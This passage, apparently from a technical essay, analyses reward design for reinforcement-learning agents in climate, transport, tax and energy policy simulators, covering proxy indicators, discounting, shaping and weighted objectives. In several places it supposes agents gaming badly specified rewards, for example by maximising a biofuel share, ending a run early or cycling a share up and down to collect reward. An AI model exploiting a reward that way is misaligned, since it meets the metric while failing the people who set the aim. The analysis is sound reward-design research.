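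At the last link, the carbon content of the fuel matters, and so do emissions from power stations and factories. Alberini and Vance tried to cover the whole chain for Germany. They used monthly registrations in each of the 16 states from January 2015 to March 2020 to estimate how purchase rebates and subsidies for charging stations had changed sales. They then calculated the cars' lifetime emissions, including those from manufacture, electricity and recycling.

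Both policies raised sales of electric cars but had a negligible effect on emissions. The rebates cost over €1,000 for each tonne of carbon dioxide saved and the charging subsidies at least €400, while the price of an emission allowance in the EU's trading system had never exceeded €105. An agent rewarded for electric car sales would have scored both policies as successes. The result depends on the time and place, since Germany then had few electric cars and got much of its electricity from gas and lignite, whereas Norway gets almost all of its electricity from hydropower.

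SERAPIS shows that progress toward a sales target for plug-in cars can outpace progress toward an emissions target, even with clean electricity. In the scenarios that keep the tax exemptions or phase them out gradually, plug-in cars reach about 99 percent of new sales by 2025. But emissions in 2030 are only about 44 percent below their 2005 level, short of Norway's 55 percent target, because older cars are still on the road.

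### When a share becomes a target

Governments have written shares of this kind into policy, so there is some evidence of how companies and buyers respond. Norway is the most successful case. In 2017 it set a non-binding target of ending sales of new fossil-fuel cars by 2025 (Electrek, *Norway reaches 97% EV sales as EVs now outnumber diesels*, 2026), and it used tax exemptions to pursue that target. Of the 179,549 new cars registered in 2025, 172,232 were fully electric and 487 ran on petrol alone. Raising the electric share served the aim, because hardly any new petrol or diesel cars now enter the fleet.

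Even so, sales reached a record in 2025 because people hurried to buy cars before the government reduced the exemption from value added tax on 1 January 2026. December registrations were 158 percent higher than a year earlier, according to electrive's *Battery-electric cars dominate Norway* (2026). The rush helped give 2025 the highest reward in the yearly table, although fewer fuel-burning cars left the fleet than in 2022 or 2023.

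A target works differently when each manufacturer has to meet it, as under Britain's zero-emission vehicle mandate, which sets a minimum share of new sales. A hypothetical manufacturer that sells 10,000 electric and 90,000 petrol cars and needs an electric share of 20 percent can either sell 12,500 more electric cars or withhold 50,000 petrol cars from sale. Withholding them reduces the number of new petrol cars, but some customers who can't buy one will keep their old car for longer, so the number of petrol cars in use falls by less than sales do.

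Average emission limits can cancel the benefit of electric cars. Suppose a manufacturer's cars may emit 100 grams per kilometre on average, and it sells ten that emit exactly that. If it replaces one with an electric car that counts as zero, the other nine may emit 111 grams each, and the total stays the same. Some rules have counted each electric car more than once. If it counts twice, the limit applies to eleven cars, so the nine petrol cars may emit 122 grams each and the total rises by 10 percent. In 2016, Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek analysed the American fuel-economy rules of the time, which gave manufacturers credits for electric cars that let their other cars emit more. Under such rules, the electric share can rise without any benefit for the climate if manufacturers use their full allowance.

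Finally, the share depends on the definition of an electric car. International statistics often include plug-in hybrids. In Norway, including them now makes little difference for new cars, raising the 2025 share from 95.9 to 97.5 percent, but it raises the share of all cars in use from 32 to 39 percent. In Germany in early 2020, it raised the share of new sales from 3.9 to 7.9 percent. A simulator with a single "electric" stock that includes plug-in hybrids would give an agent full credit for cars that may run on petrol most of the time.

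### How far along the chain to go

The best variable to reward is usually the credibly modelled one that is closest to the aim. A variable is credibly modelled if it responds to the levers through equations that someone has checked, and if its simulated values match real data from years that the modellers did not use to fit the model.

SERAPIS illustrates the second condition. Its earlier version predicted at most 192,000 electric cars in Norway in 2021, and the real number was about 433,000. After new data and recalibration, the model came within half a percent of the electric fleet in 2022, a year outside the calibration period. Most modellers would accept the size of the electric fleet as a reward variable. The error for plug-in hybrids was 3 percent in 2022, but it had reached 26 percent in the calibration years.

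One good reason to stop before the end of the chain is that the later variables may add nothing. SERAPIS assumes that a car drove 15,800 kilometres in 2020, that a petrol or diesel car burned 6.7 litres per 100 kilometres, and that each litre released 2.485 kilograms of carbon dioxide. These assumptions give about 2.6 tonnes per car a year before any allowance for biofuel. They change over time but do not depend on the taxes, so within any one year a reward for lower emissions is a reward for fewer fuel-burning cars, multiplied by a constant.

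Another reason is that a later variable can give the agent a new way to score well without achieving much. SERAPIS treats biofuel as climate-neutral, so it reaches the 55 percent target when the modellers raise the biofuel share from 12 to 30 percent, with no change to the cars. An agent that controlled the biofuel share and was rewarded for cutting emissions would very likely raise the share to its limit. Whether this helps the climate depends on how farmers and refiners produce the fuel, which the model leaves out. The number of fuel-burning cars is further from the aim but does not have this weakness.

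For these reasons, the number of petrol cars in use seems a better indicator for the SDGym experiment than the share, because it is one link closer to the aim. Switching to it would not by itself solve the problem of the one-year car lifetime. Anyone who wanted to use the model for real policy would also first have to decide how to classify diesel cars and hybrids. The table shows the whole chain for a model of Norway.

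| Link | Possible break | Evidence | Variable to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new sales → share of cars in use | Old cars stay on the road for about 19 years | Norway, 2026: about 98 percent of new cars electric, but only about a third of cars in use (OFV, Teknisk Ukeblad) | Cars in use, never new sales alone |
| Share of cars in use → number of fuel-burning cars | The fleet grows, or diesel cars replace petrol cars | Norway, 2015: share up, fuel-burning cars up by 23,000 (Statistics Norway); 2019–2025: down by 501,000, not the 625,000 that the share implies (Stokke) | Number of petrol, diesel and hybrid cars in use |
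| Number of cars → distance driven | People drive more, or the cars that go are the ones with low mileage | Norway, 2017: 15,100 km per diesel car, 9,100 per petrol car (Statistics Norway) | Distance, if it responds to the levers in the model; otherwise the number of cars |
| Distance → fuel burned | Owners of plug-in hybrids don't charge them | Roughly half the carbon of a petrol car per km, with large uncertainty (Our World in Data) | Fuel, if the model has a separate stock of plug-in hybrids and data on their use |
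| Fuel burned → carbon dioxide | Biofuel counts as zero; power stations and factories are missing | Norway: 55 percent target met only with 30 percent biofuel (*Simulating the effects of tax exemptions for plug-in electric vehicles in Norway*) | Emissions, with the biofuel share outside the agent's control |

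## Turning the indicator into a reward at every time step

An indicator such as the number of petrol cars in use changes over the years of a simulation run, and the agent needs a single number as its reward after every step. The modeller can reward the indicator's current value, its latest change or the crossing of a threshold, or give no reward until the end of the run. These options can favour very different strategies even though they use the same indicator.

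### One indicator, several rewards

Suppose an agent makes one decision a year for ten years to reduce the number of petrol cars. Here are four invented courses for a fleet that starts at 2 million. On the early course, the fleet drops to 1.5 million in the first year and stays there. On the late course, the same drop comes in the tenth year. On the steady course, the fleet shrinks by 50,000 cars every year. On the temporary course, it drops to 1.5 million in the first year and returns to 2 million in the tenth. The table shows each course's total undiscounted reward, with cars counted in millions.

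| Reward each year | Early | Late | Steady | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level: minus the number of petrol cars | −15.0 | −19.5 | −17.25 | −15.5 |
| Change: the fall in the number since last year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Binary: 1 if the number fell, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Threshold: 1 if the number is 1.6 million or less, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| End state: minus the final number, in the last year only | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

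The level reward adds up the cars in use in every year, so it favours early and lasting reductions. It suits harm that accumulates, such as carbon dioxide. The SERAPIS assumptions imply 2.6 tonnes per car per year, which means the early course emits about 11.7 million tonnes less than the late one. But the reward does not count anything after the tenth year, so the temporary course ranks a close second even though it leaves half a million more petrol cars for the following decade than any other course.

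*Reinforcement Learning in agent-based modeling to reduce carbon emissions in transportation*, by Yuan, da Silva and Glatt, used a level reward. The agent set the seating and standing capacity of public transport for 15,000 simulated residents of a city based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Its reward was the number of public transport passengers divided by the number under the original settings, a constant that does not affect which strategy is best. When the agent chose the two capacities one after the other, it reliably learned to beat the original settings. However, the reward can rise without any reduction in emissions, because a resident who switches from walking counts as much as one who switches from driving.

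A distance-to-target reward, such as minus the gap between the number of petrol cars and 1.5 million, works like a level reward until the fleet reaches the target. Below the target it penalises further reductions, unless the modeller counts only the excess above 1.5 million.

A threshold reward gives no credit for getting closer to the threshold. A fleet of 1.61 million, which just misses it, earns the same as one of 2 million, so an agent that never happens to meet the threshold during training has nothing to learn from. The reward also doesn't increase once the threshold is met, so a fleet of 1.6 million earns the same as one of 1 million.

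Modellers often combine a threshold with termination, stopping the run when the simulated country crosses a dangerous limit. This can make an otherwise sensible level reward favour crossing the limit. Suppose the run stops when the budget for tax cuts is exhausted. The early course earns −15 over ten years, but an agent that wastes the whole budget in the first year gets a single penalty of about −2, so ending the run is by far the best strategy. The modeller can prevent this by also penalising the agent for the missing years, or by making every yearly reward positive, so that a longer run earns more.

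Finally, a reward can include a fixed penalty each time the agent uses or changes a lever. This favours strategies with few interventions. Without it, an agent may change its levers faster than any government could.

### Why the years in between cancel out

To see why undiscounted changes add up to the final value minus the starting one, let f(0) be the value of the indicator at the start, f(1) its value after the first step and f(T) its value after the last. The total reward is:

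[f(1) − f(0)] + [f(2) − f(1)] + … + [f(T) − f(T−1)] = f(T) − f(0)

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The early, late and steady courses therefore earn the same total reward of 0.5. In the electric-car experiment, the electric share could stay flat for nine years and jump in the tenth without lowering the total reward.

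Since f(0) is the same for every strategy, the undiscounted change reward ranks strategies exactly as the end-state reward does, but it gives the agent feedback at every step. With an end-state reward, the agent gets one number for a run of perhaps a hundred decisions and needs many runs to find out which decisions helped. The change reward works well when the aim is a fleet of a certain size by a certain date, but poorly when the aim is to limit emissions along the way.

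### What the binary reward counts

Klu and colleagues present SDGym's binary reward as a way to regularise the signal. This makes some sense, because rewards of very different sizes can make a neural network's training unstable. But a binary reward ignores the size of each rise, so the sum of the rewards is no longer a useful measure of the indicator's overall change.

| Course of the electric share over 100 steps | Net change (points) | Total change reward | Total binary reward |
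|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 50 points, then constant | +50 | 50 | 1 |
| A rise of 0.1 point at every step | +10 | 10 | 100 |
| Up 1 point and down 1 point, 50 times | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The binary reward counts the steps on which the share rises, however small the rise. An agent trained on it should favor many small rises over a few large ones, since a large rise leaves less room for later ones. The reward doesn't penalize falls, so the agent can also earn reward by repeatedly lowering the share and raising it again.

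The binary reward could also fail in the Norway model. If the electric share rises at every step of Orliuk and Yermolova's forecast, an agent that never intervenes already earns the maximum reward, so training can't increase it.

### How discounting changes the total

The SDGym agent's discount factor of 0.99 is close to 1, but how much it reduces the weight of later rewards depends on whether a run had 100 steps or the 1,000 that the paper gives. SDGym allows different step lengths for the agent and the simulator, so the 1,000 may include simulator steps between the agent's decisions. If so, the first column below applies.

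| With a discount factor of 0.99 | 100 steps in ten years | 1,000 steps in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the last step, if the first has weight 1 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| Time until the weight has halved | 6.9 years | 8 months |
| Loss of weight per year | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| Rise in the last step that is worth as much as 10 points in the first | 27 points | 229,000 points |

With 1,000 decisions, nothing that happened to the fleet in the last few years could noticeably affect the score.

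Discounting also stops the intermediate values from cancelling out. If we multiply each change by its weight and collect the terms, the total becomes:

γ^(T−1) × f(T) − f(0) + (1 − γ) × [f(1) + γ × f(2) + … + γ^(T−2) × f(T−1)]

The part in square brackets is a level reward. With 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the final value has a weight of 0.37, and the 99 values before it have a combined weight of 0.63. The reward in the SDGym experiment therefore combined an end-state reward with a level reward that gives the most weight to the early years.

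This mixture can favour temporary gains. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, close to SDGym's with 100 steps, the change reward gives the early course 0.50, the steady one 0.33, the temporary one 0.31 and the late one 0.19. The temporary course scores higher than the late one, although the late one ends with half a million fewer petrol cars. Real policies can produce such gains by shifting purchases in time, as happened in Norway when buyers hurried to avoid the tax change of January 2026. An agent with a discounted change reward would gain reward from such a rush even if sales later fell by the same amount.

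Programmers often choose the discount factor for technical reasons. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) tuned it along with other training settings to see what helped their agent learn in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*. But the same paper notes that two well-known integrated assessment models lead to very different conclusions mainly because of their discount rates. Anyone who uses a trained strategy as policy advice should know the discount per year, which is easy to overlook because the training settings give it per step.

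If a modeller halves the step length, a run has twice as many steps, so the totals of level, binary and threshold rewards roughly double, while the undiscounted total of the change reward stays the same. In a reward that combines a change with a penalty per step, shorter steps give the penalty more weight. mujocolab, a software project for training simulated robots, avoids this by multiplying each reward by the step length. A modeller who halves the step length also needs to replace the discount factor with its square root, so 0.99 becomes about 0.995.

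### Adding hints without changing the best strategy

The change reward closely resembles a technique called potential-based shaping. Shaping means giving an agent extra rewards as hints, so that it learns faster than it would from the real reward alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The modeller assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When the simulator moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives this extra reward:

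γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best strategies never change when the reward added at each time step is the indicator's discounted next value minus its current value. They also showed that no other kind of extra reward for moving between states is guaranteed to leave the best strategies unchanged, unless the modeller knows more about the simulator or the original reward.

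*Calculus on MDPs* gives a short derivation. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel out and leave:

γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first part shrinks to zero in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The second part is the same for every strategy, so the hints add the same constant to each one's total.

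In a ten-year run, the term for the final state's potential remains. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged then requires a potential of zero in every final state. Suppose Φ is the electric share. If the modeller sets Φ to zero at the end, the last step cancels what the agent has earned from the share, which then guides learning without becoming a goal. If the modeller doesn't, the final share determines the total shaping reward, and the agent learns to pursue a higher share for its own sake.

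This suggests a simple correction if the modeller wants the SDGym agent to pursue the final share with γ = 0.99. The present reward is the new share minus the old share. If the modeller multiplied the new share by 0.99 before subtracting, the discounted total would depend only on the final share, so early gains would have no advantage. A constant share of 30 percent would then earn −0.3 per step, which looks odd but gives the correct total.

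The binary reward can go wrong because it does not come from a potential. With a potential-based reward, if the share rises by a point and falls back, the potential returns to its old value, so a strategy cannot raise its total reward by repeating the cycle. Single steps in the cycle may still earn a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but later steps cancel it. The binary reward has no such cancellation, so a strategy can gain this way. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that did not come from a potential.

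The guarantee covers only the best possible strategy. The choice of potential strongly affects how fast an agent learns, so an agent with limited training may learn a better or worse strategy depending on that choice. It is also difficult to convert arbitrary hints into a form that leaves the best strategy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a general method, published in 2015, that was found seven years later to be capable of changing the best strategy.

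### Different rewards in the same climate model

Experiments with a small climate model called AYS show what such choices do in practice. AYS is an integrated assessment model with only three variables: A, the excess carbon in the atmosphere in billions of tonnes; Y, the world's yearly economic output; and S, the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. They change each year at these rates:

change in A = emissions − A/50

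change in Y = (0.03 − 0.0000857 × A) × Y

change in S = renewable energy produced − S/50

As knowledge grows, renewable energy becomes cheaper and its share of energy use rises. The model tends towards one of two end points. At the green one, the excess carbon disappears while output and knowledge grow without limit. At the black one, the economy stagnates on fossil fuels with 350 billion tonnes of excess carbon. The model also has two boundaries, which say that carbon should stay below 345 billion tonnes and output above $40 trillion a year. It starts at 240 billion tonnes and $70 trillion, and drifts towards the black point if nobody intervenes.

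At each step, the agent can halve the basic growth rate, halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels, do both or do neither. At the start, the equations give economic growth of about 0.9 percent a year and a renewable share of 1.5 percent. Halving the relative cost of renewables raises that share to only 3 percent at first. Halving the basic growth rate makes the economy shrink by about 0.6 percent a year, and if it keeps shrinking, it will eventually cross the output boundary.

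Strnad and colleagues compared two rewards. Their survival reward gives 1 for every step inside the boundaries and 0 otherwise. Their distance reward is the distance to the boundaries, measured in units of today's distance. After enough training, agents with the distance reward always reached the green point. Some agents with the survival reward also reached it, but others steered into the "backwaters", a fossil-fuelled region close to the boundaries. From there, the economy can't get back to the green path and stays within the boundaries only if the agent keeps intervening.

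The survival reward does not distinguish between these futures. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Strnad and colleagues used, an agent that stays inside forever earns 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 25, wherever inside it stays. If the people who commissioned the simulation care which future they get, the reward has to reflect that preference. The distance reward can distinguish between the futures, but it also scores unlimited growth in output above a safe and stable level, whether or not they prefer it.

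Neither reward penalized policy changes. Near the boundaries, the agents rapidly switched support for renewables on and off, which had roughly the same effect as a smaller permanent subsidy. Strnad and colleagues suggest offering several tax levels as separate options. Penalizing each change would also discourage the switching.

In a larger model with seven variables, the same researchers found that distant consequences were hard to learn. After some training, the agent often did nothing between years 20 and 60, and carbon crossed its boundary after year 100. The agent needed many more runs to learn to act early. Discounting makes this harder. With yearly steps and a discount factor of 0.96, rewards after year 100 carry less than 2 percent of the total weight.

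In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues tested three other rewards in AYS with four learning algorithms. They give the carbon boundary as 600 rather than 345, so their results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The table includes both studies.

| Reward | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival (Strnad and colleagues) | 1 inside the boundaries, otherwise 0 | Green point or fossil-fuelled backwaters |
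| Distance (Strnad and colleagues) | Distance to the boundaries in units of today's distance | Always the green point after long training |
| Squared distance (Wolf and colleagues) | Sum of the squared gaps between the three variables and their boundaries; 0 and end of run on crossing | The most consistent success of their three rewards |
| Policy cost (Wolf and colleagues) | Squared distance, times 0.5 for one intervention or 0.25 for both | As many steps without intervention as possible, after an active start |
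| Sparse (Wolf and colleagues) | 1 at the green point, −1 on crossing a boundary, otherwise 0 | Lower performance for some algorithms |

The squared distance needs the rule about crossing because a square is never negative. Without the rule, a state far beyond the carbon boundary would score as well as one equally far on the safe side, so an agent could earn a high reward by adding large amounts of carbon to the atmosphere.

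Because the policy cost multiplies the reward instead of subtracting a fixed amount, the penalty for intervening shrinks as the world gets closer to disaster. One intervention lowers the reward by 2 points when the squared distance is 4, but by only half a point when it is 1. A shrinking penalty may be reasonable if crises make drastic policies easier to pass, but it is a strong assumption that the formula leaves implicit.

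The other two rewards produced the same opening, so this formula does not explain the agents' early action. Under all three, about three quarters of the first 50 actions combined both interventions, and the rest only made renewables cheaper. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the model has a bottleneck near the start, which leaves successful agents little choice. The reward mainly affected what the agents did afterwards.

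The learning algorithm mattered as well. Of the four algorithms, PPO scored highest with the squared distance but did comparatively badly with the other two rewards. A modeller who had tested only PPO might have concluded that those two rewards were useless, although two of the other algorithms learned well with all three. The starting point could matter even more. From some starting points, the agents seemed certain to fail under any of the rewards, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that even the best strategy could not have succeeded there. These results come from three random seeds in a very simple model, so they give only a rough idea of how the rewards differ.

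Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, divided the AYS world among several agents. Each has its own economy and renewable knowledge, but they share one atmosphere. The agents reached the green point in over 90 percent of test runs when they worked towards the same goal, but rarely when they had opposing rewards. The researchers judged both groups by whether the world reached the green point, so they could compare agents with entirely different rewards. An agent may score well on its own reward even if its group fails to reach the green point.

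### When a proxy trains better than the aim

Rewarding the quantity people care about can work badly, even when the simulator computes it. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) found such a case in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*. They wanted to train agents to control traffic lights at a simulated crossroads so as to minimise carbon dioxide emissions. Every five seconds, the agent decided which direction got a green light. They trained separate agents with rewards based on emissions, average speed, queue length, braking, and a combination of queue length and braking, then compared the emissions.

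The agent trained on emissions improved only during the first simulated hour and ended with higher emissions than the agent trained on speed. A reward combining queue length and braking produced the lowest emissions, while a reward based on braking alone did not reduce them.

Schumacher and colleagues then measured how closely each reward tracked emissions during training. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. A value of −1 means that hours with higher rewards always had lower emissions, and +1 means that they always had higher emissions.

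| Reward | Kendall's tau with emissions | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | −1.00 | Early improvement, then no further progress |
| Queue length and braking | −0.89 | Lowest emissions |
| Speed | −0.83 | Low emissions |
| Queue length | −0.36 | Some reduction, then no further progress |
| Braking | +0.51 | No reduction |

The first value is −1 by definition, since that reward is emissions with the sign reversed, but this perfect correlation did not help the agent learn. Schumacher and colleagues therefore call a reward expressive if it correlates with the aim in the right direction, and informative if an agent trained on it gets close to the best score that any agent has achieved on that reward. The emissions reward was only expressive, the braking reward was only informative, and the speed reward was both.

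They suspect that emissions make a poor training signal because they depend on many things the agent can't control, such as how many cars arrive. Timing may also be a problem, because a queue pulling away at a green light probably emits more for a few seconds than one idling at a red light. The immediate reward may therefore penalise an action that cuts emissions over the next few minutes. Average speed, by contrast, rises as soon as the queue moves.

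With longer training or a different algorithm, rewarding emissions directly might have caught up. Each training run lasted only about 21,800 steps, or some 30 simulated hours. The learning method estimates future rewards with a frozen copy of the agent's network, which Schumacher and colleagues updated every 10,000 steps, so only twice per run. They tested one crossroads and got similar results with steady and varying traffic.

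There is also no simple way to find a good proxy. Schumacher and colleagues could not predict which combinations of rewards would work from how each reward performed alone. Queue length and braking each did poorly alone, but worked best together when they had equal weights. Queue length and speed looked promising as a pair, but the agent did well only when queue length had almost no weight.

This complicates the earlier advice to reward the credibly modelled variable closest to the aim. In the car example, the share of new sales responds to a tax change at once, while emissions respond only over years. An agent might well learn faster from sales, even though they are a worse indicator. The safest way to use such a proxy is to train agents on several rewards, including the aim itself, and choose the agent that performs best on the aim. The modeller could also use potential-based shaping, which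 Schumacher and colleagues did not test, by keeping emissions as the reward and using average speed as the potential. The agent would then get quick feedback, and the best strategy would still be the one with the lowest discounted emissions.

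## Weighing several aims in one reward

An agent rewarded on a single indicator will give up anything else for the smallest improvement in it, as the one-year car lifetime showed. The obvious remedy is to add the other concerns to the reward, but then someone has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others.

Modellers have four main ways to weigh several aims. A weighted sum multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results. A product multiplies the quantities together. A hard constraint sets a limit that the agent can't break. Modellers can also train agents with many sets of weights and let people choose among the resulting strategies.

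### Prices for cars and households

Suppose a government wants fewer petrol cars but also cares about public spending and about households that can no longer get around. A weighted sum could look like this:

reward = v × petrol cars removed − public cost − w × stranded households

Here v is the value in euros of removing one petrol car, and w is the harm in euros to a household that loses a car it needs. In the invented figures below, each additional electric car requires a subsidy of €10,000. Path C relies on strict parking limits and new buses, which cost less but don't reach everyone.

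| Path | Petrol cars removed | Public cost (€ billion) | Stranded households |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (replacement) | 500,000 | 5 | 0 |
| B (addition) | −100,000 | 9 | 0 |
| C (fewer cars) | 600,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| D (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If removing a petrol car is worth €20,000, the total rewards in billions of euros are:

| Harm per stranded household (w) | A | B | C | D | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
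| €10,000 | 5 | −11 | 8 | 0 | C |
| €20,000 | 5 | −11 | 5 | 0 | A and C |
| €30,000 | 5 | −11 | 2 | 0 | A |
| €40,000 | 5 | −11 | −1 | 0 | A |

The preferred path changes from C to A when w passes €20,000. Path B, which earned the highest reward under the electric-car share, now comes last.

The other weight, v, is the value of removing a petrol car, and it matters just as much. If w stays at €20,000, D is best when v is below €10,000, A is best when v is between €10,000 and €20,000, and C is best when v is higher. If a government wants to give more weight to removing petrol cars and raises only v, it therefore ends up stranding 300,000 households.

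The definition of each term can also change the result. Suppose the mobility term counted households that gain a car as well as those that lose one, and path B gave 500,000 households their first car. With v at €20,000, B would then score higher than A once w exceeded €32,000.

Setting all the weights to 1 is not neutral, because the result depends on the units. If we count cars and households in thousands and costs in billions, A wins with 495 points. If we count costs in millions instead, A falls to −4,500 and D wins.

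### Limits, and paths that no weights select

A hard constraint doesn't need a price. A spending limit of €2 billion rules out paths A and B no matter how much the government values removing petrol cars. But like a threshold reward, the limit doesn't reflect how far a path's cost is above or below it.

Constraints can also select compromises that a weighted sum can't. Suppose the spending limit applies and a halfway version of path C costs €0.5 billion, removes 300,000 petrol cars and strands 200,000 households. It strands more than half as many households as C because buses run often only once many people use them. The average of C and D also costs €0.5 billion and removes 300,000 cars, but it strands only 150,000 households. With any weights where w is positive, the halfway path scores below that average, so either C or D must score higher than the halfway path.

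Yet a government might reasonably prefer the halfway path if it considered 300,000 stranded households politically impossible and doing nothing unacceptable. A limit of 250,000 stranded households would select it. One path dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The halfway path isn't worse than C or D on every count, so none of these paths dominates another. The paths that no other path dominates form the Pareto front. Path B is not on it, because doing nothing costs less, leaves fewer petrol cars and strands no more households.

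### Equality multiplied by productivity

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, used a product to train an agent that sets income taxes. Their simulated economy has four or ten people who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn coins. The people also learn by reinforcement learning, each pursuing a personal utility that rises with coins and falls with labour. At the start of each of ten tax years, the tax agent sets the rates for seven income brackets, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Its reward is the change in this number:

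welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of people and the Gini index measures inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one person has everything.

When a reward multiplies measures together, the percentage change in each one matters, rather than its units. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper with the same main title, reported 47 percent more equality and 11 percent less productivity than in a free market without taxes. The product of the two was therefore about 31 percent higher (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

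A product still contains a value judgement, even though it has no visible weights. An economy with perfect equality and 500 coins scores the same as one with an equality of 0.5 and 1,000 coins. The rate of exchange between equality and coins also depends on their current levels. With 1,000 coins, a rise in equality of 0.01 makes up for a loss of about 25 coins if equality is 0.4, but only about 12 if it is 0.8. A product also needs quantities that can't become negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

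This particular product also ignores how hard people work. Zheng and colleagues tested a second objective that does include labour, a weighted sum of everyone's utility in which poorer people count for more. They compared their tax agent with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in a simple economy where everyone makes one decision. The agent beat it on both objectives:

| Objective | Gain over the Saez tax, 4 people | Gain over the Saez tax, 10 people |
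|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | over 12 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Weighted utility | over 8 percent | 2 percent |

The objective also affected how existing taxes compared. The Saez tax always did better on weighted utility than a simplified version of the US federal income tax, but the federal tax often did better on the product, especially with ten people. The agent learned similar taxes for both objectives with four people but different ones with ten, where rates were generally lower when it optimized for the product. People who accept all the simulator's predictions could therefore still disagree about which tax is best.

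### Inferring the weights from what governments did

Much of the same team then applied the method to the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) simulated the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. Each state agent chose how strict its restrictions were, and a federal agent chose how much money to pay people directly. Each pursued a weighted sum:

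F = α × H + (1 − α) × E

H is a health index based on deaths, and E is an economic index based on output. Trott and colleagues scaled both so that a fully open state has H = 0 and E = 1, and a fully closed one has H = 1 and E = 0. This removes the difference in units, but it makes the meaning of α depend on how bad those two extremes are in the simulator.

They estimated each state's α from its actual policy in 2020. They simulated this policy to obtain H and E, then assumed that the best achievable combinations lie on a curve of the form E = (1 − H)^x that passes through the state's own result. The inferred α is the one for which that result is the best point on the curve. (The formula printed in the paper maximises over α itself, which would almost always return 0 or 1, so they presumably computed what they describe in words.) Setting the derivative of F along the curve to zero gives:

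α / (1 − α) = x × E / (1 − H)

For an invented state with H = 0.6 and E = 0.7, x is 0.39 and α is about 0.41. Under this method, that α would imply that the state cared somewhat more about the economy than about health, on these scales.

This inference makes the strong assumptions that the government pursued only these two goals, combined them linearly, knew roughly what its restrictions would do and chose the best available policy. If the invented state had wasted money and reached only E = 0.6 with the same health result, the inferred α would rise to 0.46, even though the state cared no more about health.

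The experiment's results contradict the assumption that governments chose the best available policy. Under the inferred weights, the trained strategies raised federal welfare by 4.7 percent and did better than the real policies in 33 of the 51 state-level jurisdictions. Either the governments made mistakes or they cared about things the formula leaves out, and in both cases the inferred weights are doubtful. Trott and colleagues say they inferred weights to make the comparison with real policies easier, and that future users should set priorities first.

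The choice of weights greatly affected how much the trained strategy paid out. With the inferred federal weight, it paid an average of $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the ratio of the federal government's health weight to its economic weight, the payments rose to $4.4 trillion, and states could impose stricter restrictions as a result.

The experiment also used hard constraints. A state could change its restrictions at most once every 28 days, and the federal government could change its payments only every 90 days. These limits prevent the rapid switching that agents learned in the AYS climate model, without anyone having to decide how heavily to penalize a policy change.

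### A composite reward for an electric utility

Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Affordable Energy*, present DR-Gym, a simulator of an electric utility and, in their main experiments, 50 residential buildings. When wholesale electricity is expensive, the agent can offer customers a credit of up to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and those who accept use less. The reward at each step is:

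0.01 × (0.3 × revenue − 0.5 × consumer cost − 0.2 × grid stress − 0.3 × rise in bill risk)

Revenue and consumer cost are averages per building. Bill risk is the average of the highest 5 percent of bills, so the last term protects customers from extreme bills. A daily budget averaging about $100 limits the credits, and 95 percent of any unspent money carries over to the next day.

An agent trained on this reward scored higher than four simple rules, such as always offering 5 cents. It also reduced bill risk by 18 to 24 percent compared with offering no credits, and the utility still made money. The higher score shows that the agent can learn from the reward, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues wanted to demonstrate, but it isn't evidence that the weights are right.

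They warn that badly chosen weights could lead an agent to raise revenue at customers' expense, and recommend weighting consumer cost at least as heavily as revenue. Some algebra explains why. Customers pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour minus the credit c, and the utility earns 15 cents minus the credit and the wholesale price p. In dollars, and leaving out the factor of 0.01, the first two terms of the reward for each kilowatt-hour are:

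0.3 × (0.15 − c − p) − 0.5 × (0.15 − c) = −0.03 + 0.2c − 0.3p

A credit moves money from the utility to its customers, so its direct effect on the reward depends on the difference between the two weights, here 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If revenue had the larger weight, every credit would directly lower the reward.

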